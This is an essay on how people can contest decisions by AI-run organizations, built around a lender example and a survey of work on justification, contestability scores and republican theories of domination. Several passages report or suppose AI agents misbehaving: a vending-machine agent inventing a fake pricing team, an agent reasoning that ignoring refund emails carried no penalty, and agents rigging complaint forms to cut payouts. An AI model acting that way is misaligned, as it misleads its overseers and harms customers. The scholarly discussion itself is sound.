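People who can see how a decision was made still need a standard to judge it by. In *Beyond Explainability* (2021), the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that an organization should justify a decision against a norm outside the system, meaning a stated standard for good decisions, such as a law or a lending policy.

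Suppose the lender has declared that it lends to people who are likely to repay. The woman can then try to show that her neighbours with similar incomes and clean records repay as often as anyone else. If she succeeds, the postcode penalty fails the lender's own test. Without a declared norm, the lender could answer that she scored too few points, which only repeats the refusal and uses the model's own behaviour as the standard for judging it.

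Several philosophers and computer scientists have since taken this side. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct helps people contest it more than access to the algorithm's inner workings does. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, hold that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, add that the person who receives the decision must accept the reasons as justifying it. This condition is demanding, because a borrower who needs the money may not accept any reason for a refusal.

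Henin and Le Métayer also designed a tool, Algocate, that generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider the idea sound but the tool hard to use, because an organization would have to write out all its norms in formal logic and rank the strength of every argument. A lender, for example, would have to decide in advance whether a perfect repayment record outweighs three changes of job in a year.

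Freiesleben and colleagues make a more modest proposal, which holds decision makers to their own principles and sets aside challenges to those principles. This would help the woman if the lender has her income wrong, and it might help her if the postcode penalty predicts repayment badly. It wouldn't help if the penalty predicts well and she thinks it is unjust to judge her by her neighbours.

It also matters who writes the norm. If the lender's policy agents can replace "lend to people who are likely to repay" with "make loans that earn at least 20 euros", they can justify every refusal of a small loan in advance. A norm gives people something to appeal to only if the agents can't rewrite it when they lose a challenge, so the shareholders or a legislature would have to set it. The directors of a human-led bank can rewrite their policy too, but they usually have to do so in a meeting and under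 their own names.

### Giving contestability a score

Regulators and auditors could more easily demand contestability if they could measure it. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) reviews 92 papers and derives more than twenty criteria for contestability. For example, people should be able to challenge the data and assumptions behind a decision as well as its outcome, a challenge must have some chance of changing the result, and nobody should suffer for bringing one.

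They then propose a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1. An organization fills in a questionnaire about eight properties of its system. For each property, it divides the points it earned by the maximum and multiplies the result by a weight, and the score is the sum. One of their examples is a bank that refuses loans with a model it can't fully explain and reviews appeals internally:

| Property | Weight | Bank's points | Contribution |
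|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |

Moreira and colleagues give the bank a total of 0.44, but the contributions add up to 0.51. They also give it full marks for safeguards, even though they note that it doesn't promise to protect people from retaliation for contesting its decisions. Without those marks, the bank would get 0.39.

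The weights are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Explainability counts for more than openness to contestation and ease of contestation combined. Those two properties make up only 0.19 of the total, so a system that let nobody contest anything could still score 0.81 if it did perfectly on the rest. That is well above the score of the bank, which does hear appeals.

Their formal definition of contestability is better in this respect, because part of it depends on how often challenges succeed for the group that succeeds least. A lender couldn't do well on that part by reversing decisions only for customers with lawyers. The score has no such component. It does give one of its ten points for ease for publishing statistics on past appeals.

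For an AI-run organization, the score's most important omission is whether a human or an AI makes the decisions. The questionnaire asks how autonomous a system is, on a scale that ends with no human oversight, but the answer doesn't affect the score. A lender whose AI complaints agent rules on every appeal could therefore score as high as one with a staff of human reviewers.

Moreira and colleagues scored the example systems themselves, and they acknowledge that the score relies on subjective assessments. The points for quality of explanations are supposed to come from a survey of users, but the paper doesn't describe one. For now, the score is most useful as a checklist, and a regulator shouldn't accept a high total as proof that people can contest a system's decisions.

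### Disputes as formal dialogues

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) instead represents the dispute in a form that a computer can process. The affected person and a representative of the organization take turns making arguments, each with a premise and a conclusion.

In the woman's case, the lender begins by asserting that it should refuse the loan, and it doesn't have to give a reason until she asserts the opposite. It might then reply that applicants need an income of 2,000 euros a month and she earns less. She can respond with a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion, such as an exception for people who have repaid earlier loans, or she can dispute the claim about her income. If she disputes her income, the lender points to its record of 1,400 euros and she produces her payslip. Arguments based on evidence generally beat bare assertions, but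 someone has to decide which of two pieces of evidence is stronger. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough reply.

This would give her the exchange of arguments that Sarra finds in the GDPR, and that exchange could also cover the rule. Besides factual errors, Dignum and colleagues list arguments such as that a decision is unfair, that the organization applied the wrong norm, or that it treated a similar person better. They don't try to let people challenge the organization's overall direction, since a dialogue starts from a decision about someone.

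If a computer is to judge the dialogue or help judge it, the institution would have to fix a strict list of allowed arguments and evidence. If the lender's list doesn't include unfairness, the woman can dispute her income but can't challenge the postcode penalty. Dignum and colleagues reply that people could contest the list as well.

They published the proposal as an ideas paper and haven't tested it on people. One of them has helped build a prototype arbitrator, and they say the approach still needs empirical validation. Other researchers have run experiments on how people judge different kinds of appeal, but it is unknown whether an ordinary borrower could conduct a dispute in this form without help.

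### Challenges by groups and outsiders

If contestability protects only individuals, as assumed in the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied, it misses everyone who doesn't complain and any harm that shows up only across thousands of decisions. Supporters of the design view acknowledge this weakness in appeals and rely on third-party scrutiny and participation during development to make up for it.

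Australian administrative law already divides the work this way. Individuals can appeal against government decisions, while bodies such as the ombudsman investigate faults that no single case would reveal. Lyons and colleagues suggest a similar split for algorithms, with appeals for individual decisions and audits for systemic problems such as discrimination. An auditor with the lender's records could compare refusals across every postcode in the country, which the woman cannot do because she knows only about her own case.

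Participation could go further, because people who help plan a system can question its purpose and whether it should exist. They might ask the lender to commit to small loans before its policy agents have calculated what the loans cost. If the lender had to agree to such requests, participation would come close to human direction.

In practice, organizations rarely give participants that much power. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) finds that most participatory AI projects only inform or consult people, which puts them well below shared control on the ladder of participation that the American planner Sherry Arnstein drew up in 1969. It is also cautious about scrutiny by outsiders, who may learn a great deal about a system and still have no way to make the organization change it. It cites a study that found Canada's federal register of AI systems makes the systems visible without giving people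 a way to contest them. It also describes how New York City's law on bias audits established compliance with a procedure but left it to other mechanisms to fix what the audits found.

### Who controls the channel

Every proposal so far has the same weakness, because the organization people want to challenge usually builds the means of challenging it. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) compares contestation with repair, and its example of John Deere tractors shows how this can fail. Farmers could replace a broken part themselves, but the tractor wouldn't work until a certified technician had validated the repair with the company's software. The company offered repairs but controlled their terms and timing. Some farmers turned to pirated software, and farm groups later sued.

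An organization can narrow an appeals process just as easily. Lyons and colleagues list questions its designers have to answer, including who may contest a decision, which parts of it they may challenge, whether a human or an algorithm reviews it, and what redress is available. They wonder whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision again. The lender could accept appeals only from refused applicants, only about errors in their data, and have a second copy of the complaints agent hear them. A successful appeal would only allow the applicant to apply again. The lender could still advertise an appeals process, and the woman could use it to correct her income, but not to challenge the postcode penalty.

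Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision makers gain little from giving people evidence to use against them. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 real disputes over AI and found institutions denying responsibility, playing down the harm, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, delaying or making limited concessions, and restricting contestation. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, which probably include more than the usual share of stubborn institutions. The study therefore shows that organizations use these tactics, but not how common the tactics are.

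AI could make the problem worse, though this is an extrapolation from organizations that people run. If a bank run by people wants to discourage complaints, managers have to approve a worse form, and one of them might object or talk to a journalist. A bank's AI agents could test twenty versions of the form in a weekend and keep the one that led to the fewest payouts, even if they were told only to cut costs.

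Alfrink and colleagues recognize that an organization could use adversarial procedures to cover for its own negligence. They would require it to account for all the decisions that led to a dispute, so that a reviewer can trace them. This helps if the records are accurate. But the vending machine agent that invented a four-person pricing team could presumably have fabricated minutes of the team's meetings too, so someone outside the organization would need to keep the records or at least check them.

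The reply that people can contest the list of permitted arguments has a similar problem. If the lender also hears that challenge, it can reject it on any grounds it likes. Someone other than the lender has to set at least part of the procedure, as the Fair Credit Billing Act does for American credit cards. A comparable statute for automated lending could require lenders to accept objections to a rule. The lender could still make its form tedious, but the form would have to include a space for the woman to write about her postcode.

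## The republican view: power over people must answer to their challenges

Suppose the lender has none of these faults. Its form is short, its records are accurate, and its agents approve everyone likely to repay. The woman gets her 800 euros the same day. Republican political philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not the American party, would still object to her position, because the lender could have turned her away for any reason and neither she nor anyone acting for her could have stopped it.

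### The kindly master

Republicans usually explain this with the example of a slave whose master is kind. The master never interferes, so the slave works, travels and spends as he likes. If freedom means that nobody obstructs you, which is roughly what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the slave is free as long as the master stays kind. Republicans deny that he is free at all, because he does everything with the master's permission and has good reason to keep the master happy.

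The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to turn this thought into a theory. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, penalize it, mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. They dominate you in that choice if they can interfere more or less at will, even if they never do. An employer who could fire staff for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets everyone speak freely at election time.

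That would make domination very common, so Pettit treats it as a serious complaint only when it affects basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as moving house, associating with others, getting material resources and making contracts. People don't need protection against trivial penalties. Under what Pettit calls the eyeball test, they have enough protection in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

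Some interference doesn't make anyone less free. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro. It also borrows Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard.

Good treatment by an AI-run organization therefore wouldn't resolve the republican complaint. Customers of Anthropic's office shop benefited from its lenient chief executive agent, but they had no claim to this leniency, and a stricter model could have ended it overnight. Only snacks and office novelties were at stake, so nobody's basic liberties were in danger. They could be if a lender, an employer or a landlord operated the same way.

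*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the argument to superintelligent AI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Much safety research has since tried to ensure that powerful AI would be friendly. Sparrow replies that a kind owner's pet is still a pet. Even an AI that was certain never to want to harm us would dominate us, because it would still be able to harm us. We would be free only if it couldn't act against our interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

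Sparrow concludes that there is strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. This conclusion depends on assuming that a superintelligent AI could defeat every attempt to control it. But a court can still fine an AI-run lender, and its shareholders can switch it off. People may therefore be able to control its power, and republicans think contestation is one of the ways to do so.

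### Why a power to contest makes other power less arbitrary

Republicans object to arbitrary power, which its holders can use as they please, without taking account of the interests and opinions of those it affects. They don't want to abolish all power over people. A lender that couldn't refuse anyone would soon run out of money to lend, and a state that couldn't interfere with its citizens couldn't protect them from each other.

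Something must force people with power to take account of the interests and ideas of those they affect. Their own judgment of what is good for others isn't enough, since the kindly master already has that. In a 1997 passage that Sparrow quotes, Pettit proposes that a decision stops being arbitrary if people can "more or less effectively contest" it when they find it doesn't reflect their interests or ideas. The people affected decide when to object, and the decision-maker has to defend the decision with reasons that others can accept.

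Sparrow describes such power as "hostage to reason", meaning that the people in charge must listen to reasons and must lose their power to act if their own reasons fail to convince. An AI complaints agent could listen very well, but the policy agents would still be the woman's masters if they could then carry on as before.

A power to contest can be effective without constant use. Pettit's *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) compares the public to a newspaper editor, who controls what appears in the paper in several ways. Editors have interventional control when they reject an article or have it changed. They have inhibitory control when writers leave something out because they expect trouble from the editor. And they have virtual control over an article they print unchanged, because they could have stopped it and so share responsibility for it.

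Borrowers could control a lender in the same ways. A reviewer might remove the postcode penalty after a complaint, or the policy agents might never introduce it because they expect complaints. If the agents introduce a rule that borrowers know about and accept, the borrowers have virtual control over it without doing anything.

A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence against contestation, since the lender may be behaving well because people could appeal. But a lender that hides the penalty will also receive few appeals, so the number doesn't distinguish the two lenders. The second lender's borrowers have no control of any kind, because they can't choose not to challenge a rule they have never heard of.

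Inhibitory control may also be weaker over AI than over the governments Pettit has in mind. Ministers worry about bad press and the next election. In the simulated business competition described earlier, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. If AI agents running a real company reasoned the same way, the prospect of complaints would restrain them only when complaints hindered their goals. A fine would hinder an agent told to make a profit, but embarrassment might not.

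### The author and the editor

Pettit doesn't think contestation is enough. In the 2002 paper, he argues that democracy needs both authorial control, which the people exercise together, mainly through elections, and editorial control, which they exercise as individuals and groups. Both are meant to base policy on public reasons, which are considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant, even if people weigh them differently.

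| | Authorial control | Editorial control |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | The people as a body | People as individuals and groups |
| What they do | Look for policies, or choose those who will | Challenge policies and have them amended or rejected |
| Main means | Elections, occasional referendums | Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, protest |
| Mistake it prevents | Missing a policy that public reasons support | Adopting a policy that serves only some people's interests |

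A country with elections but no way for people to contest decisions is open to two kinds of tyranny. A majority can vote for its own interests against reasons that everybody accepts, or insiders with office, money or connections can shape policy to serve their own interests without anyone noticing. Contestation without elections would let people get bad policies thrown out, but it would put nobody under pressure to come up with good ones.

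The lender's small loans show why the second danger matters here. Suppose everyone in town agrees that people need a cheap way to borrow 800 euros. An editor can object to an existing policy, and so might block the decision to end these loans. But if the lender had never offered them, the editor would have no policy to object to.

Pettit admits that the line isn't sharp, because editors who negotiate with writers often become something like co-authors. The paper's best example comes from the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who studied how Victorian Britain came to regulate factories, emigrant ships and the treatment of children. MacDonagh found that the reforms followed scandals and public outrage, and that the election of reforming politicians didn't explain them. So protest can produce new policy as well as stop old policy, but in this case it worked by frightening a government that had to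 care about its public image.

It is unclear how authorial control applies to a private lender, which no electorate chose. Pettit developed the theory for states, and in the 2026 paper he treats the power of companies as something the state should restrain by law. On that view, borrowers don't need to elect the policy agents. They share in authorial control as voters, because their representatives can require lenders to offer small loans or forbid them to use postcodes.

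One might still ask why everyone the lender affects shouldn't simply vote on its policies, now that software makes voting cheap. Pettit considered electronic referendums in 2002 and rejected them as a normal way to govern, because the results can contradict each other even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three borrowers vote on the lender's policy:

| | The lender should serve everyone who can repay | If so, it should offer small loans | It should offer small loans |
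|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each borrower's answers are consistent. Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting procedure can rule this out for every possible set of opinions while treating all voters and all questions alike. Someone who wanted to contest the result would have no coherent reasoning to challenge. Pettit therefore prefers representatives, who can notice a contradiction and revise one of their decisions.

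An AI-run lender could have the same problem without holding a vote. If one agent sets prices, another writes the advertisements and a third decides which loans to drop, their decisions may not form a policy that anybody could defend. People could contest the lender's policy only if some person or agent were responsible for making it coherent.

### What contestation needs, and the forms it takes

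Pettit sets out three preconditions for contesting power by argument instead of by force. People need shared reasons, so that a challenger can appeal to something the other side already accepts as relevant. They need transparency about what the authorities are doing and how the authorities justify it. And they need to trust whoever hears a challenge enough to believe that good challenges will succeed and bad ones will fail.

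People can share reasons with a lender if it has declared a norm, as Henin and Le Métayer recommend, and can't rewrite that norm when it starts losing a challenge. Transparency would mean recording the reasons for a policy when the agents adopt it. Trust is harder. Pettit cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people tend to accept a ruling if they regard the process as impartial, whether or not they like the result. This is encouraging for courts, but it also means that a process may satisfy people just by looking impartial. For example, the vending machine agent made up a pricing team with a compliance officer, which is the sort of process that would reassure people.

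Where the preconditions hold, people can contest decisions reactively by appealing to a court, tribunal or ombudsman, writing to newspapers, or marching. Representatives can also contest on their behalf. Pettit counts the parliamentary opposition among these representatives but thinks campaign groups for causes such as the environment or consumer protection are probably more important. In the lender's case, a consumer association, which would also help neighbours who don't know about the penalty, would matter more than the woman's own letter.

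Pettit counts regulation as contestation too. Editors give writers guidelines to avoid correcting the same fault in every article, and constitutions forbid what citizens would otherwise have to challenge repeatedly. A statute against postcode penalties would likewise spare borrowers from having to challenge each one. But calling this contestation stretches the word, because no one has to challenge anything once the statute is in force. Someone who thinks rules protect people better than appeals could agree with Pettit about the statute without crediting the theory of contestation for it.

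### Algorithmic domination

Several writers have extended the theory to algorithms, starting with work that companies manage through an app. The software can set a courier's deliveries, the time for each one, the route and the pay. A courier who can't question any of this is subject to uncontrolled power, even when the pay and assignments are good. The company's owners decide what the software should achieve and can change it when they like, so on this account the owners dominate the courier, with the software as their instrument.

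In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) makes a similar claim about AI in core sectors such as healthcare and public administration. Maas gives three reasons why those who shape a system dominate the people it affects. Developers and deployers make the decisions that matter, the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to hold anyone to account, and wider social and economic structures strengthen the position of developers and deployers while making it harder for others to challenge their decisions.

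Because of those structures, Maas doubts that better explanations or voluntary participation would solve the problem, and considers giving participation "teeth" and changing who owns AI systems. Most of the design proposals don't go that far and leave ownership unchanged. In an AI-run organization, the shapers would include whoever trained the underlying model, which may be a company that doesn't know of the lender or its customers.

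Hamilton looks at online advertising and social media. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window so that ring advertisements don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, yet he has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm. The example shows power working without interference, but hardly a loss of freedom by Pettit's own standard, which sets trivial penalties aside. A more serious case would be a borrower who stops buying cheap groceries because she fears that the lender's agents will notice. Hamilton also has a more serious worry about elections, which is that executives and foreign parties can influence a country's politics through platforms. National governments struggle to hold them to account because the companies are multinational and change their products quickly.

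In *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, de Zwart argues that automated systems that learn from examples make meaningful contestation practically impossible, because there is no stated rule for everyone to know and argue over, and what should be a political question becomes a technical one. Such a system might refuse a loan applicant because she statistically resembles people who failed to repay, whereas other systems apply rules that a person wrote, such as a minimum income. De Zwart concludes that public institutions should prefer systems with explicit rules, especially for high-stakes decisions, and might use research on simplifying complex models into such rules.

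This is right about the transparency Pettit requires, since a learned model doesn't by itself provide reasons for its decisions. But "impossible" seems too strong. The woman could still test the decisions against the lender's declared norm without finding a rule inside the model, though somebody would have to give her the repayment figures for her neighbourhood. Language-model agents complicate this further, because asking one for a rule will readily produce one. She would need some way to check that the lender had actually applied it.

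### Can an AI system dominate anyone?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that recent republicans tend to treat domination as a relation between agents. On this view, a storm can ruin a farmer without dominating him. If AI systems are more like storms than masters, handing decisions to them might even make people freer.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defend a version of this view for the enforcement and administration of law. They point out that police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" have a lot of discretion over whom to search, even if voters approved the standard and courts hear complaints about it. They argue that replacing the officers with an automated system should reduce domination, because the system has no will or intentions, applies its rules without discretion, and is unaffected by whether people are polite to it.

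One objection is that the system carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for some systems. Their example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. If citizens have no influence over the bank's officials, customers can't contest the decisions, and the criteria aren't ones that everyone could accept, the algorithm merely carries out the bankers' will. It might still be better than a loan officer's whims, since applicants would at least know what to expect. To promote non-domination properly, the system would need to be open to challenge, under the authority of the people's representatives, and based on factors that everyone can accept.

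Sparks and Jayaram add that the appeal could go to an automated system, because a human reviewer brings discretion back in. EU law takes the opposite position. Automated appeals make some sense for a speeding camera, but less for the lender's agents, which differ from the systems Sparks and Jayaram describe in every respect that their argument relies on. The policy agents write the rules as well as applying them. At Anthropic's shop, staff talked an agent into believing in an election that had never happened, so customers may have good reason to flatter and cajole an AI manager, as people do with a master.

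The lender's agents may even have a will in the relevant sense. For Pettit, an agent is a system that reliably pursues a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world. Some agents only follow ready-made plans, like a team of lifeguards with a drill for each emergency, while others, like a local council, make new plans as circumstances change. Pettit applies this distinction to groups of people, but his definition of an agent doesn't require people, and AI that sets a lending policy to make a profit looks much more like the council.

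For Pettit, a dominator must also know that it has the power to interfere. An AI agent that can close accounts and considers this power when planning arguably meets that condition too. Someone who thinks knowledge requires consciousness would disagree, and would have to look for the dominator among the people behind the agent.

Some people will usually hold power over those whom an AI-run organization affects. In *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, Müller (2023) argues that algorithmic rule limits how some people can wield power over others but doesn't take the power away from those who deploy the system. Andon Labs holds such power over the workers at Andon Market through their AI manager. The lender's shareholders hold it over the borrowers, as long as the shareholders can change the lender's aims.

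Suppose the shareholders have died or lost interest, the agents renew the lender's contracts themselves, and nobody knows how to change its instructions. The borrowers then have no human at the lender to argue with. They have a master in the strict sense only if AI can dominate people, although some republicans hold that social structures can dominate without any dominator. Either way, the borrowers can complain to the state. Pettit points out that a complaint doesn't need an offender, because it can go to a bystander who is able to put things right, and the state is his main example. A government that lets such a lender operate without any means of stopping it has failed its citizens, whether or not AI can dominate.

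### Firms that people can leave

A lender that reports a default that never happened hurts the woman's chances with other lenders too. This weakens one argument for treating companies differently from governments, which is that people can switch lenders but can't easily escape the state. On Pettit's definition, the false report is interference, and so is closing her account. A single refusal to lend may not be, because the lender is keeping its own money and may take away no option she already had.

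The ability to leave reduces a firm's power. A shopper who dislikes Luna's prices can go to another shop, and has little need for a tribunal. But Pettit counts employers and corporations among those who may dominate people, and thinks welfare laws should ensure, among other things, that nobody can impose bad contract terms on a person by exploiting their need. Someone who needs her car repaired by Monday to keep her job cannot easily shop around.

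Pettit doesn't think exit is enough, even for the state. A state has "corralling" power if it can keep people inside its borders. A constitution can remove that power by guaranteeing the right to leave, but the state could still dominate those who stay, by singling some out or by imposing whatever laws it liked on everyone. The comparison isn't perfect, since leaving a country is much harder than leaving a bank. It fits better if most lenders license the same model, because a borrower who switches lenders would then face the same policy.

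Aytac (2022) argues in *Digital Domination* that social media companies can interfere with the contestation that democratic government depends on, because they can decide which political speech people see. Aytac calls this quasi-public domination, because a private company holds the power but uses it over people in their role as citizens. Aytac therefore rejects the picture of these companies as service providers whose users freely agree to their terms. The argument would cover an AI-run platform or news service, but not the lender, whose customers can still protest freely.

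Exit also doesn't help people who were never customers. The garage owner who loses trade when the lender stops making small loans has no contract to cancel. It is doubtful that the lender dominates him, since it hasn't directly changed any of his options, and Pettit's theory gives him a weaker claim than the definition of an affected person might suggest.

### Kolodny's challenge

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In a 2023 book that Pettit discusses at length, Kolodny argues that people object mainly to subordination, which means ranking below another person, and less to being exposed to someone's will. In his view, only individual human beings can subordinate us, so calling a person inferior to a corporation is a kind of category mistake.

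If that is right, an AI-run organization with nobody behind it would subordinate no one, and a large part of the complaint against it would disappear. Müller's reply, that people still deploy the system, works only as long as there are such people. Pettit's reply works even without them. It holds that people under a master's power resent first of all what the master could do to them, and that their low rank is mostly a consequence of this. Kolodny's view also gives goodwill too much weight. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. On Kolodny's view, Nora would no longer be subordinated if Torvald regretted that power and never used it, but she would still need his permission. Borrowers would be in the same position with a lender whose agents were always kind.

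Kolodny also objects that domination, as republicans define it, is impossible to escape. Any group of people strong enough to overpower you could in principle join forces against you. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated.

Pettit answers that republicans care about what an existing agent can do. The possibility that an agent might come to exist, or might acquire the power to interfere, is different, and is worth worrying about only as far as it is likely. Strangers who could overpower you but don't know they would back each other up don't form an agent that can interfere with you. Hostile racists in a café do form one if each knows that the others would join in.

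This refutes the claim that domination is everywhere, but it makes domination depend on what the powerful happen to know. If the lender's software gives its agents access to customers' bank accounts and no agent has noticed, then on Pettit's view the customers aren't yet dominated in this respect. They will be as soon as an agent reads the documentation. Pettit accepts that the powerful are likely to discover such powers, and he treats this as a risk of future domination. AI agents that explore their tools as they work could discover them soon.

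Kolodny also objects that if the people together are strong enough to control the state, they are strong enough to dominate any individual, if only by choosing not to restrain the state. Pettit replies that the people are more like the lifeguards than the council, because they have ready-made plans for voting, suing and protesting, but none for acting together against one citizen. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

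That may be true of a whole people, but it isn't true of a financial regulator, which can simply decide to leave the lender alone. Borrowers who rely on a regulator to control the lender therefore also need a way to contest the regulator's decisions. The woman in the SCHUFA case could do this by going to court.

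## The sceptical view: appeals correct cases and leave the course alone

Sceptics accept that the woman could get the loan if she can take the lender to court, and the regulator too if it ignores her. But they doubt that any number of such challenges would give people control over what the lender does. They have mostly studied welfare offices, immigration courts and digital platforms, all run by people, so applying their arguments to an AI-run lender takes some extrapolation.

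### Appeals are a biased sample of errors

American courts once hoped to make welfare decisions fairer and more accurate by giving claimants hearings. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare payments. Simon points out in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* that the Court had in mind individuals claiming relief for themselves, in a process separate from the agency's everyday work.

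The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that hearings and appeals can't by themselves keep a welfare system accurate, fair and prompt. Few people who receive a wrong decision appeal it. He assumed that those who do aren't typical, and that an organization that learns about its mistakes from appeals will therefore work on the wrong ones. Mashaw wanted agencies to manage quality directly, for instance by checking samples of all their decisions.

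Suppose the lender makes these mistakes in a month:

| | Wrong decisions | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried applicants refused | 200 | 80 |
| Casual workers refused | 1,000 | 50 |
| Applicants given loans they can't repay | 800 | 0 |

Anyone who used the appeals to decide what to fix first would start with the salaried applicants, although the lender wrongly refuses five times as many casual workers. The 800 people with unaffordable loans may be harmed most, but they don't appear in the appeals at all, because hardly anybody appeals against an approval. An AI agent told to reduce successful appeals could do so by treating salaried applicants better and changing nothing for the rest.

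Something similar happened in the American system of disability benefits, where administrative law judges decide disputed claims inside the Social Security Administration. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, describe a judge in West Virginia who decided 1,284 cases in 2010 and granted benefits in 1,280 of them. The successful claimants had no reason to complain, and the agency generally can't appeal its own judges' decisions. A whistleblower and the *Wall Street Journal* eventually exposed the judge, who later admitted taking kickbacks from a local lawyer.

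Appeals also put little pressure on the judges who refuse claims. An average judge decided about 540 cases a year, and the federal courts sent back about six of them. In 2015 the agency paid 38 million dollars in fees to successful claimants' lawyers, enough to employ about 240 more judges. Gelbach and Marcus calculate that if hiring those judges lightened the workload enough for each judge to avoid seven errors a year, it would prevent more mistakes than the courts were correcting.

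But appeals can still be a cheap way to find errors, even if they are a poor measure of how common errors are. Between 2011 and 2015, the agency checked a random sample of approvals and found grounds for concern in about one in five. The courts sent back 43% of the appeals they received. Gelbach and Marcus admit that this comparison is crude, and it sets approvals against refusals. Still, they estimate that the agency's audit office, which had 119 staff, would have needed over 1,000 more to catch as many flawed decisions as the courts did.

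An AI-run lender wouldn't have this staffing problem, because an AI auditor could recheck every decision overnight. This supports the sceptics' argument, though the auditor would still miss wrong figures that only applicants can spot.

Analysing complaints together could also correct for the bias. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches individual reports for groups that suffer disproportionate harm. In tests on vaccine incident reports and mortgage decisions, it identified the right groups from relatively few reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that individual reports reveal harms, but that people can act on the reports only after someone aggregates them. The casual workers in the table might still go unnoticed, since only one in twenty of them appeals. *From Individual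 Experience to Collective Evidence* acknowledges that such systems may need to account more carefully for who reports and who doesn't.

The managerial alternative can also fail. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied more than 500,000 cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over American veterans' benefits. Under the Board's audit program, an elite group of attorneys corrected legal errors in randomly selected draft decisions. The Board had presented the program as a way to reduce appeals and defeats in court, but the record of later appeals showed that the reviewed decisions fared no better than those the attorneys never saw.

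Researchers could test Mashaw's argument by comparing the mistakes that appeals reveal with the mistakes in a random sample of all decisions. The argument would be much weaker if the same groups and the same kinds of error appeared in both. Researchers would also have to talk to people who did not appeal. Lens did this on a small scale in *Seeking Justice*, interviewing 59 New York welfare recipients who had received notices stopping or reducing their aid to learn why some appealed and others did not.

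### A bad rule, correctly applied

Even an unbiased sample of errors would leave out harmful decisions that apply the policy correctly. If the lender's policy includes the postcode penalty, a reviewer who has to follow the policy will find nothing wrong. Harm was also built into the rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful averaging method to calculate supposed welfare debts.

In Freiesleben and colleagues' model, a lender estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay, given what it knows about her, and approves the loan if *p* is above its chosen threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.90 and the woman's true probability of repaying, given her real income, is 0.88. Refusing her is then what they call epistemically correct, because the lender has estimated the risk accurately and applied its own threshold.

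Yet out of 100 applicants exactly like her, 88 would have repaid, and the lender turned all of them away. By its own principle of lending to people who repay, it got those 88 wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues would let them contest the refusals on that ground, but each would need evidence that she is one of the 88. None of them could argue that the 0.90 cutoff is too strict, because the proposal sets aside challenges to the lender's own norms. This limit is practical, since most disputes over algorithms never reach a court and an organization is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own principles.

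*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It defines contestability as one person's ability to change a past decision about them, and treats whether a model should be used on a whole population as a separate question, partly because answering it requires different information. This is a sensible way to organize research, but it means a lender could have perfect contestability in this sense without anyone ever questioning its model.

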